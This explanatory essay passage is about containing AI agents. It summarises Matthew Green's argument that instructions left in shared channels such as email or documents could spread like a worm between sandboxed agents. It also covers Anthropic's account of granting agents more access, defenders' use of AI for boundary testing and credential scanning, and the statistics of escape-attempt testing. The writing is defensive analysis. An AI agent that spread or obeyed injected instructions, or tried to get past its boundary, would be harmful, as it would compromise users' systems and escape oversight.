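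In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another if they share a channel, because one agent can leave instructions there that change what another does (Green, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026). Personal assistants share many such channels, including email, chat and documents. Green argues that this provides the ingredients for a worm, an attack that spreads from one agent to the next.

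In Green's example, a worm could spread even if every sandbox worked perfectly, because its instructions travel through a channel that the agents need for their work. The risk is the same as with the assistant whose tickets reach an agent that deploys code, except that a worm can keep spreading. Narrow permissions still limit the damage at each step. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside tests.

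Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the probability of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic says safeguards and training have steadily lowered the probability, while the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely, because the agents have become so useful that withholding it would mean losing too much useful work. Anthropic benefits from selling agents with this kind of access, but its account fits the pattern in which companies respond to better behavior by granting more permissions. Total risk can then stay the same or rise even as agents become less likely to misbehave.

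### How AI helps defenders

Other defenders can have AI systems search their boundaries for flaws, as OpenAI does with its own models. Defenders have an advantage over an agent trying to get out because they can read the source code and test the boundary as often as they like before they put anything valuable behind it.

AI can also help people find and remove stray credentials. Scanners that look for exposed passwords and tokens often raise false alarms, so people learn to ignore the warnings. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that GitHub cut customer-confirmed false alarms by 75% after it improved how its AI scanner examines the code around a possible credential. The figure doesn't measure how many real credentials the scanner misses. But people are more likely to act on warnings when fewer are false, and removing exposed tokens leaves fewer for an agent to find.

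How much this helps depends on who adopts the tools. The newsletter also describes an argument that defenders need broad access to AI with strong cyber capabilities because attackers already have capable open models. Its proponent would require hospitals, defense companies and other critical institutions to adopt AI defenses by set dates, but he still expects substantial damage from 2027 onwards, before most defenders react. Kapoor and Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology, also think AI could plausibly shift the balance towards attackers. They consider the outcome uncertain but think the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent action.

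Testing by defenders also has a statistical limit. If a company makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past its own boundary and all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%. That is reassuring for a single assistant that rarely looks for a way around the boundary, but much less so for a company with thousands of agents, because even a 0.1% chance per attempt would make a success likely within a few thousand attempts. The company can run more tests, but it has to repeat them when it changes the software or switches to a more capable model.
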